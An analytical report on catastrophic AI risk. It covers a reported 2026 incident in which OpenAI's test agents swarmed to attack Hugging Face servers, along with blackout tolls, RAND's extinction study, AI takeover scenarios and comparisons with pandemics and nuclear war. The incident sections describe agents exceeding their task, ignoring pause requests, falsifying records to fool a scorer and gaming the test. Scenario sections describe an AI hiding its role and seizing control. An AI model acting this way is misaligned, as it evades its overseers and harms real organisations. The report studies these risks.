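These agents were a swarm in the strict sense. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR's investigators sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents tried experiments likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results might help the others. Others acted as recruiters for these experiments, looking for agents that had little computing budget left.

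But the agents often coordinated poorly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When one agent hesitated because its task did not cover attacking a real company, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A bad goal can spread through a swarm this way, much as a false sighting can spread among drones that share a map.

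#### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they spent much of their later effort trying to understand or deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find earlier test runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked.

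They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version only checked the flag, so the agents gained nothing in the test by attacking Hugging Face.

This behaviour does not show that the agents intended to destroy anything. They ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but wrecking those servers would have destroyed the information they were looking for. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt and his colleagues found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. When agents falsified records of their actions, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer.

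The agents were unsafe even though their motives were harmless. Many joined the attack even after recognising in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. A few days earlier, agents had used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it stopped working. A swarm that searched a power company's computers for test answers might cause an outage in the same way. But it would have no reason to keep the power off for months unless a blackout helped it reach its goal or someone had ordered one.

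The swarm also depended completely on OpenAI's resources. OpenAI had launched the agents and was paying for their computing power, so the swarm did not have to copy itself. Early on 12 July many of the runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR's investigators could not discover. These runs included all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their totals are approximate. They did not examine how badly the attack had compromised Hugging Face, or whether the attacking agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last the world will get.

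Similar behaviour appeared in one of AISI's own tests. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Detection, shutdown and defending agents

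OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. OpenAI repaired the affected service in early July, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents built a new one within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults the company for failing to act on these signs.

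On 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, OpenAI first detected the activity that led it to discover what was happening. The next day, it connected this activity to Hugging Face and started containing the agents. Hugging Face had already cut them off on 13 July, without access to their messages. A company can shut down a swarm quickly when it owns the computers and understands what is happening, but in this case understanding took much longer than the shutdown.

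Companies that provide AI models can also cut off customers. Anthropic banned the accounts of the Chinese-speaking hackers who had attacked some 50 organisations. But bans only work on attackers who need a company's servers. Anyone can download and run an open model, and AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Bans may therefore delay attackers who rely on open models by half a year, but they would not delay a state with its own models and data centres.

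Defenders can use the same abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 for approved security specialists and said the model had found previously unknown flaws in the engine that powers Google Chrome, which Google then fixed. One repair can protect every computer that installs it, and an attacker then has to find a new flaw. This advantage is smaller for power stations and waterworks, whose control equipment may stay in use for decades and whose operators dislike stopping it for updates.

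Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, as drones with the same software do. Dubber and Lazar want researchers to develop traps and false data that would confuse an agent or lure its copies into isolated systems. A trap that works against one copy may work against most of them. The copies could avoid this by changing or by using different models, but coordination would then be harder.

Dubber and Lazar are more pessimistic about diplomacy. They expect a ban to fail because code is cheap, easy to deny and easy to leak, and because inspectors could not verify compliance. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. But states have agreed on bans they could not fully verify, including the one on biological weapons, and they could still repair their grids under an imperfect treaty.

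### What past failures did

Cyberattacks harm people less directly than drones do, because the damage depends on what the attacked computers control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people do not usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic. This may be because the largest failures so far have not been catastrophic.

| Event | What stopped | Recovery |
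|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Within about 6 hours |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at companies in dozens of countries | About 10 days at the shipping company Maersk |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | About 97% in 6 days |

In the Ukrainian case, intruders spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies before they switched off the electricity. Engineers drove to the substations and turned it back on by hand. Some control centres could not work normally for months, but customers had power because people could run the equipment without those centres.

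The American government estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers, while its employees kept much of the world's container trade moving with paper and phone calls. The faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and technicians had to restart many of the computers one at a time. Nobody has linked any of the three events to a large number of deaths.

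But in all three, the damage came in one burst, and nobody kept attacking while people made repairs. Dubber and Lazar's swarm would. How much of the time a system stays down then depends on two speeds:

share of time down = repair time ÷ (repair time + time to break in again)

If engineers need six hours for a repair and the swarm needs a week to get back in, the system is down about 3% of the time. If repairs take ten days and the swarm gets back in after one day, the system is down 91% of the time. The first case would be a serious nuisance, while the second could kill many people.

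Running equipment by hand helps operators recover, because a swarm cannot reinfect a switch that isn't connected to a network. Dubber and Lazar therefore want operators to keep manual controls and paper records, and to divide their networks into separate parts. Ukraine's engineers could already work by hand in 2015, but operators who have replaced local staff with remote control might recover much more slowly.

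Physical damage would be harder to repair than software damage. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace. A swarm that destroyed many of them could cause a long blackout without staying inside the network. No cyberattack has yet done lasting physical damage to a large part of a power grid.

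### How many people a long blackout kills

Researchers estimate blackout deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected in a normal period. The last column of the table shows how many people would have to go through the same event for one million to die.

| Blackout | People affected | Length | Extra deaths | People needed for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 90 | 89 billion |
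| Texas, 2021 | About 10 million | Several days | 246 to 700 | 14 to 41 billion |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | Up to 11 months | 2,975 | 1.1 billion |

The New York estimate comes from the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell. The lower Texas figure is the state's official count, and the higher one is a BuzzFeed News estimate. Researchers at George Washington University calculated the Puerto Rican figure, which covers the first five months after Hurricane Maria.

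A blackout as short as those in New York or Texas would kill fewer than a million people even if it hit everyone on Earth. At the death rate in Texas, the higher of the two, about 570,000 would die. Most people can manage for a few days with the food and water they have at home, and hospitals can run on generators. If the blackout lasts longer, medicines spoil, generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and people who depend on dialysis or oxygen cannot get treatment.

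At Puerto Rico's death rate, a blackout would kill a million people only if it lasted for months and affected more people than live in the United States, the European Union and Japan combined. The hurricane also destroyed roads and houses, so not all of the 2,975 deaths resulted from the lack of power. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from outside, and many more people might have died if every neighbouring region had also lost power. At ten times the death rate, a blackout would have to affect about 110 million people to kill a million.

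In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario close to that size, in which a cyberattack damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people, some for weeks. Lloyd's put the economic cost at between $243 billion and $1 trillion but did not estimate deaths. If the blackout lasted for months and killed people at Puerto Rico's rate, about 84,000 would die. Even at ten times that rate, fewer than a million people would die, all in one region of the world.

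William Graham, who led a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, gave a far higher estimate of deaths at a congressional hearing in 2008. He suggested that only about 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population, might survive a lasting loss of infrastructure. He based this on how many people a rural economy had supported in the past, not on a model of a blackout. His estimate implies that about 90% of Americans would die, a thousand times the share of Puerto Ricans who died (about 0.09%). The death rate in a year-long blackout across a continent would probably lie between the two, but no modern society has been through one.

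To cause a million deaths, a software swarm would therefore have to keep power, water, fuel and communications down together in several parts of the world. These failures reinforce one another, because repair crews need fuel and telephones, and fuel pumps need electricity. But the United States has about 3,000 electricity companies and 50,000 community water systems, with different equipment and software, and the intruders in Ukraine needed months to prepare an attack on three companies. Thousands of agents could prepare many attacks at once, which is the best reason to think AI changes the danger. They would still have to break into each system again whenever its operators recovered it, or damage equipment that nobody could quickly replace.

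One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, the level the survey counted as catastrophic. The same expert expected attacks by AI agents to be large and impossible to prevent entirely, but "likely recoverable if we prepare".

Ukraine has had more practice at restoring power after attacks than any other country. Since October 2022, Russia has repeatedly struck its power stations and transformers with missiles and drones, causing more physical damage than any cyberattack has. Ukrainians have lived through long winter blackouts, and some have died as a result. But repair crews, imported electricity and small generators have kept most of the country running, and the loss of power has killed far fewer than a million people.

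## From mass killing to collapse or extinction

Mass killing leads to collapse only if it also destroys what the survivors need to live and they cannot repair it. An attack that killed a million people would leave 7,999 of every 8,000 people alive. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, yet most of the worst-hit countries had working governments and industries again within a couple of decades.

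Robots could make repair harder if they had already replaced the people who do it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which hijacked machines wreck the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, directly endangering about a million people and disrupting a third of America's container shipping. Afterwards nobody would trust the robots, but there might be too few trained people to take over their work. One such attack would not bring down a country, but similar attacks on every port and power company at once might, because no region could send repair crews to another.

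### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

Extinction would take far more than mass killing. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

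There is a large gap between the death of almost all humans and the death of all of them, though Critch and Tsimerman group the two together. If an attack killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would survive. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000.

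Each further death takes more searching because the survivors become rarer while the area to search stays the same. If each drone flight covers 4.5 square kilometres, as in the earlier example of searching Ukraine, searching all the world's land once would take about 33 million flights. The table assumes that people are spread evenly over that land.

| People still alive | Share killed so far | What an average flight passes over |
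|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0% | 240 people |
| 80 million | 99% | 2.4 people |
| 800,000 | 99.99% | 1 person in 41 flights |
| 8,000 | 99.9999% | 1 person in 4,100 flights |

Real survivors would gather near water and farmland, which would help an attacker. But they would be people every earlier attack had missed, so they would be harder to reach than average, and many would be indoors or underground. Searching the oceans for ships would take another 80 million flights.

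Turchin expects bunkers to protect people for months but not much longer. Nuclear submarines can stay at sea for half a year or more, although he thinks underwater drones could hunt them. He says drones might never reach the most remote islands, but the few people there would have to rebuild civilisation from nothing.

Whether they managed it would depend partly on how many separate groups they formed:

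chance that everyone dies out = qⁿ

If 800,000 survivors formed 80 groups, and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 4,600 (0.9⁸⁰). This assumes that the groups die out independently, but a long global winter could ruin all their harvests together. An attacker who kept hunting the survivors would also raise every group's chance of dying out. If that chance rose to 99.9%, the chance that all 80 died out would be 92%. A swarm would therefore threaten survivors much more if it could keep operating for years than if it killed a few more people on the first day.

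Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, and she calls her work a first step. She did not estimate the chance that survivors would live on but never recover modern technology.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes discussion of extinction by AI as mostly vague and seldom setting out the steps. In a 2025 study, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to set them out. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They gave no probabilities because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

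The team examined three methods. A search like this can refute the hypothesis but not prove it, since there may be methods the team never considered.

A RAND team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the threats it studied to kill everyone. The nine nuclear states have just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

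The team could not rule out extinction by disease. Engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they infected, but some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to kill them by other means.

The third method was to heat the planet deliberately. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, but could not say what AI would contribute.

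Studying the methods separately probably makes extinction look harder than it would be for an attacker who combined them, as the team accepted. A disease might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. A much smaller humanity would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What robots would add

According to the study, an AI would need four abilities to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

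1. It must adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It must control the physical systems that do the killing, such as missiles or chemical plants.
3. It must persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It must keep running when no people are left to maintain it.

The study considers robots and drones mainly as a way to spread a disease or to act in the world without human help. They were not among its three cases, so it did not test how much a large robot force would change the result.

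Robots would clearly help an AI to act physically, but they would not give it the goal of causing human extinction. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under an enemy's control, but the worst outcomes in their table are general warfare and a series of mass-casualty attacks, not extinction.

Robots could help an AI keep a plan secret by replacing workers who might ask questions. But nobody can hide millions of robots, so the AI would need people to welcome them for some other reason, such as profit or national defence.

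Robots matter most for running without people, although that takes machines that can mine, repair and build rather than attack drones.

Today's AI systems fall short on several of these points. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face made some progress on evasion and access, but they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

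### An AI that is in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because people surrender long before that, and that RAND had overlooked this. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 7,800 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill people by any method, over any length of time.

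Time would solve much of the survivor problem. An AI that ran the food supply, the borders and the population registers would not need to search the Earth with drones. If it prevented all births, the last person would die within about 120 years without any attack. The Observatory's example of the occupied Netherlands also supports its argument through evidence it doesn't mention. The occupiers used detailed registers and the help of Dutch officials to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, most of whom would have been harder to find without control of the state.

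But an AI could take its time only if it first gained control of every country able to fight back. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and foreign armies ended the occupation five years later. The AI would also need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it, although it might simply want their land or let pollution kill them.

RAND's result therefore applies to an attack on a world that can still resist. It is little reassurance about a world that has already lost control, where the decisive events happen before anyone launches a drone.

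### Who would maintain the machines

Even an AI in full control would depend on electricity and working computers. RAND's team expected that a disease that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI runs on. An AI that did not care about its own survival could accept this, but it would have to kill everyone in one attempt, because nothing would be left to hunt the survivors.

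Turchin later built an argument on this point in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. People who expect AI to kill everyone often assume that it would use self-replicating molecular machines, which it could build quickly and in secret. Turchin asked whether an AI could still kill everyone in a world where such machines are impossible and no AI becomes vastly more intelligent than humans.

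In his answer, the AI first gains power in one country and rules through human leaders who hide its role. It then builds an industry there in which robots do all the work, including making more robots. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological and nuclear weapons and sends drone swarms to hunt down the survivors.

Turchin admits that the middle stage is dangerous for the AI. Other countries could see the factories and bomb them, or build their own AI systems in the meantime. The robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and chip factories would be the hardest part. He suggests that construction might take around a year. That looks far too short, because an industry starting at 1% of the world economy would need nearly seven doublings, or almost seven years if it doubled every year. He also expects the AI to put much of the industry underground,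 but an economy that large would be hard to hide anywhere.

*One does not simply replace the humans* similarly argues that to survive without people, an AI would have to take over every step from mining silicon to making chips, casting metal and assembling the finished machines. Until then, it would do better to cooperate with people, even if it planned to kill them later, and people would have years in which they could discover its plans.

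Readers of Turchin's post disagreed about how few robots could rebuild from what people left behind. One thought a single robot could do it with a roomful of equipment and some rooftop solar panels. Another expected that robot to wear out long before it could make a chip. Readers who thought a few robots would be enough answered that two could build four out of old car parts, and four could build eight. They added that solar panels last 25 to 30 years and that the robots could scavenge chips until they learned to make simpler ones. A sceptic replied that each generation of scrap-built robots would be less reliable and precise than the one that built it.

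If the sceptic is right, starting with more robots only delays their dying out. Suppose that 1,000 robots build an average of two each before they break down, and that each new generation builds 20% fewer per robot than the last. The fourth generation is the largest, with about 4,200 robots, and the eighth has fewer than 500. If the process started with a single robot, no generation would have more than about four. To avoid this decline, the robots would need precise tools and reliable parts, so an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait until robots ran the factories.

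### The drones in AI 2027

AI 2027, the best-known story of extinction by AI, follows the same order. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a forecast in story form, with two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China both hand more and more of their industry and armed forces to AI systems because each fears the other. By the end of 2028, AI-run economic zones produce a million robots a month. The two countries then make peace and entrust their affairs to a joint AI that secretly has its own aims.

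In mid-2030 this AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It uses drones only afterwards, to kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Both sides had built large drone forces during their arms race, but no drone army fights humanity in the story.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors spend half a sentence on this last step, in which drones find and kill the survivors. Their production figures make it plausible on land. If production began at a million robots a month and doubled in a year, the factories would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. If each robot made one search flight, together they could cover almost all the world's land once. The story does not explain how drones would find submarines, but an AI that controlled every port could wait for the crews to run out of food.

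The drones can finish the killing only because the disease leaves so few survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the disease would kill so many. He calls the biological attack far from a "slam-dunk" once the defenders also have powerful AI. If their defences saved one person in a hundred, the drones would still have to kill 80 million people, about the population of Germany.

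Buterin wants individuals to have their own loyal AI systems. Kokotajlo replied, in the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that in *AI 2027*'s race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. That answers Buterin within the scenario, but the two still disagree about whether every advanced AI would fail people at the same time in reality, and that question doesn't depend on the number of drones.

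### Turchin's estimate of 1%

Turchin's 2018 paper is unusual in giving a probability for drones alone. He thought extinction by drone swarms was technically possible and put the chance at about 1%. The paper includes no calculation or time period for this figure.

He describes three events that would all have to occur: advanced general AI arrives late, armies build up much larger stocks of drones, and somebody accidentally orders the drones to attack all humans. If each event had a 22% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about 1%. At 10% each it would be 0.1%, and at 50% each it would be 12.5%. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these values.

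The chain also stops too early, because it ends when drones receive an order to kill everyone and leaves out how they would carry it out. Vermeer argues that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, since someone or something would have to keep overcoming obstacles until the end. Drones launched by mistake would run out of power while people were still alive on islands and at sea, unless other machines kept resupplying the drones.

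Large drone stockpiles, one link in the chain, are easier to imagine than they were in 2018 because factories now make drones by the million. But another link, a long delay before general AI, looks less likely than it did then because AI has advanced quickly.

Turchin thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to collapse in a world war, but he gave no figure for this. In such a war, he expects nuclear weapons to destroy cities and bunkers, diseases to spread to remote places, and drones to attack people who are scattered or only lightly protected. Preparing for one of these dangers can expose people to another, since those who leave a city to escape bombs or infection may have to cross open country where drones could attack them.

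This claim is more convincing than the 1% because the drones would only have to keep enough farmers, drivers and repair crews from working while a damaged society tried to feed itself. They would not have to find everyone. Survivors could then lose the technologies they depended on, and Turchin thinks such a decline could end in extinction much later. The decline would have to begin with a war between great powers.

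## How the scenario compares with other routes to catastrophe

A war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons alone. Comparing swarms with other ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe helps show how much they add to the danger. In an engineered pandemic, somebody releases a contagious disease that AI helped them make. In a nuclear war involving AI, software misleads, hurries or replaces the people who decide whether to launch. In a gradual loss of influence, people hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that governments and companies no longer need people.

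| | Robot swarm | Software swarm | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war involving AI | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm spread by itself? | No | Between computers, but not between people | Yes | Partly, through fallout and famine | Yes, through competition |
| Cost and skill needed | At least $400 million for a million deaths; ordinary engineering | Cheap to run; needs very capable AI agents | Cheap materials; rare laboratory skills | Billions for an arsenal; little extra for its owner | None, since nobody has to plan it |
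| Largest plausible toll | Millions, in a war or siege | Hundreds of thousands, or more if blackouts last for months | Hundreds of millions or more | Hundreds of millions, perhaps billions | Anything from nobody to everybody |
| Can the user control it? | Largely | Poorly, once copies escape | Hardly at all | The launch, but not the retaliation or the climate | There is no single user |
| How visible is the preparation? | The machines are visible, their purpose less so | Hard to see | Hard to see | Arsenals are visible, command software is not | Visible, but it looks like ordinary progress |
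| How good are the defences? | Good at bases, poor in cities | Repairs work, detection is slow | Good if there is enough time | Very poor | Untested |
| Has anything like it happened? | Only far smaller attacks | A swarm broke into a company in 2026, with no known deaths | Natural pandemics, but no confirmed attack | Two bombs in 1945, and false alarms since | Only in part |

### Spread and death toll

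A contagious disease, unlike a drone attack, needs no further effort from the attacker after its release. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round (2²⁰). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this ability to spread around the world as a basic difference between engineered diseases and conventional weapons. The 1918 influenza, a natural virus, killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of humanity. The same share today would be more than 220 million.

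No deliberately released disease is known to have caused a pandemic. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and the origin of Covid-19 remains disputed. Accidents might therefore be a better precedent than attacks.

Old war plans give an idea of how many people nuclear weapons could kill. Maas and colleagues cite an American plan from 1955 that would have killed 60 million people, and one from 1962 that would have killed 285 million in the Soviet bloc and China. Daniel Ellsberg, a former war planner, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once planners included fallout over neutral and allied countries.

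Famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that a war with only 100 bombs would put two billion people at risk of starvation. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion. Other scientists doubt that so much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so these figures are much less certain than estimates of deaths from the explosions.

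A gradual loss of human influence might kill nobody at first. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of this work, leaders have less reason to care what people want. Any country or company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, so the process can continue even if most people dislike it. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are a partial parallel, since many give their citizens little say. People without influence might still live comfortably, or might lose the land and food they need, so a single estimated death toll would mean little.

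### Control, secrecy and defence

A commander using drones can choose whom they attack, stop launching them when the enemy surrenders, and take over a city with its buildings intact, none of which is possible with a disease. In a 1969 report, United Nations experts warned that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale chemical or biological warfare would last, and that the country that started it would be in as much danger as its enemy.

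*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic's argument that even capable actors avoid biological weapons because they cannot protect themselves from the effects and because treaties ban such weapons. The treaties are a weak reason, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The danger to the attacker is a better one, but it would not restrain a cult that wanted everyone to die, or an AI system, which cannot fall ill.

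One researcher proposed that states could deter attacks with non-contagious biological weapons instead of nuclear ones. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons, replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015 that they are a poor deterrent because their effects are uncertain, the enemy can defend against them, and they have to remain secret to work. A government that revealed which disease it had prepared would give its enemy time to stockpile the right vaccine.

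Drones do better than biological weapons on two of Koblentz's points. Armies in Ukraine use drones every day and can measure how well they work, whereas no army has comparable experience with biological weapons. A state can also show its drones publicly without making them useless, though its enemies may respond by buying more interceptors. Drones seem more like biological weapons in that defences can limit the harm, since nets, shelter and interceptors all save lives.

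Koblentz notes that masks, vaccines and medicines can limit a biological attack, and that an incubation period of days or weeks gives doctors time to act. His examples, such as anthrax and smallpox, are known diseases. A new disease would be harder to stop. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, in about 11 months, yet far more than a million people died in that time. No comparable defence exists against a large nuclear attack, so states rely on deterrence.

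Millions of drones are hard to hide, even if a state can say they are for an ordinary war. A biological weapons programme can fit into a few buildings that look like any other laboratory. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes from defectors like the senior officials Koblentz mentions.

### What the weapons cost

Maas and colleagues compare the cost of Aguirre's hypothetical drone attack, which would kill 100,000 people for $40 million, with the prices of nuclear weapons. The last column of the table assumes that each nuclear warhead also kills 100,000 people.

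| Weapon | Price | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| American B61 bomb | $4.9 million | $49 |
| B-52H bomber with 20 B61 bombs | $140 million | $70 |
| Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million | $162 |
| North Korean warhead, without a missile | $18–53 million | $180–530 |
| Aguirre's 200,000 drones | $40 million | $400 |

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. If only one drone in twenty succeeded, the cost per death would rise to $4,000, making the gap much wider.

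However, these prices leave out most of the cost of having nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing its Minuteman III missiles would cost about $141 billion, including new launch sites and command centres. For a force of 400 missiles, that is about $350 million each, roughly ten times the price of a Minuteman III without warheads. Only a state that already has an arsenal can ignore most of these costs when it considers an attack.

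Maas and colleagues also repeat a much-quoted 1969 estimate, which they attribute to a UN study, that puts the cost of "one civilian casualty per square kilometer" at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Prices have risen about ninefold since then, so the biological figure would be around $9 today. Comparing this figure with the cost of drones is misleading for several reasons, although it seems to make biological weapons far cheaper.

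The unit of the $800 figure is unclear. It could be a price per casualty or per square kilometre attacked, and a casualty may be dead or only injured. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, $800 per square kilometre would be eight cents per resident, while $800 per casualty would be 10,000 times as much. Aguirre's $400 is a price per death, so it cannot be compared with either.

The estimate also appears to ignore the cost of developing a weapon. The UN experts concluded in 1969 that chemical and biological weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon", because a country must also pay for testing and delivery systems. According to *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a New Zealand Press Association newspaper report from that July, the experts expected nuclear weapons to require a larger total investment than biological ones, but by far less than a factor of 800.

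Most biological weapons programmes have also failed to produce what their leaders wanted. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over six decades, but its work on engineered diseases seems to have stayed at an early stage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years on anthrax and botulinum weapons and failed at every stage. If a $10 million programme has a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of one working weapon is $1 billion, even if the materials are cheap. AI could lower this cost mainly by raising the chance of success.

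### AI in nuclear command

Maas and colleagues consider AI in nuclear command more dangerous than drone swarms, mainly because the nuclear weapons already exist. Killing a million people with drones would first require building and delivering millions of machines, whereas in a nuclear crisis an AI system would only have to contribute to one wrong decision.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

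extra expected deaths per year = change in the yearly chance of war × deaths in the war

A small increase in the risk of nuclear war can outweigh a large risk of a smaller attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a large nuclear war is 0.5% and that such a war would kill 300 million people. If AI raises the chance by a tenth, to 0.55%, it adds 150,000 expected deaths a year. A swarm attack that kills a million people would need a yearly chance of 15% to add as many.

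Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. Governments could let AI choose nuclear targets or authorise a launch.
2. AI could speed up the fighting, or leaders could believe that it had, so they would have less time to decide.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids and intelligence networks.
4. False information made with AI could mislead leaders and the public during a crisis.
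5. AI could help attackers break into the networks that control nuclear weapons.
6. AI could help a state find its rival's nuclear submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting or make the rival fear one.

Some of these routes would lead to a deliberate war, for example if a state thought it could destroy every enemy submarine. Others would lead to war by mistake, for example if an early-warning system reported missiles that did not exist, or if a hacker from a third country made two rivals each think the other was attacking.

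The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to the first item on the list. When leaders switched it on during a crisis, it could start a nuclear launch if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with Moscow, though a small human crew still took part. Maas and colleagues found little sign that any state wanted full automation, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does little about the other five dangers, because an official who makes the final decision may still rely on wrong information or have only minutes to check it.

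Diplomacy has weakened since Maas and colleagues wrote their chapter. The New START treaty, which then limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

The boom in drone production has dated Maas and colleagues' production figures more than their ranking. Nuclear arsenals can still kill far more people than drones can, however many Ukraine and Russia make. Their argument is weaker on the link to AI, because they do not estimate how much AI raises the chance of war. AI could also lower that chance if it helped officers recognise false alarms.

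### AI and biology

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further through most of the steps, even when they did not finish.

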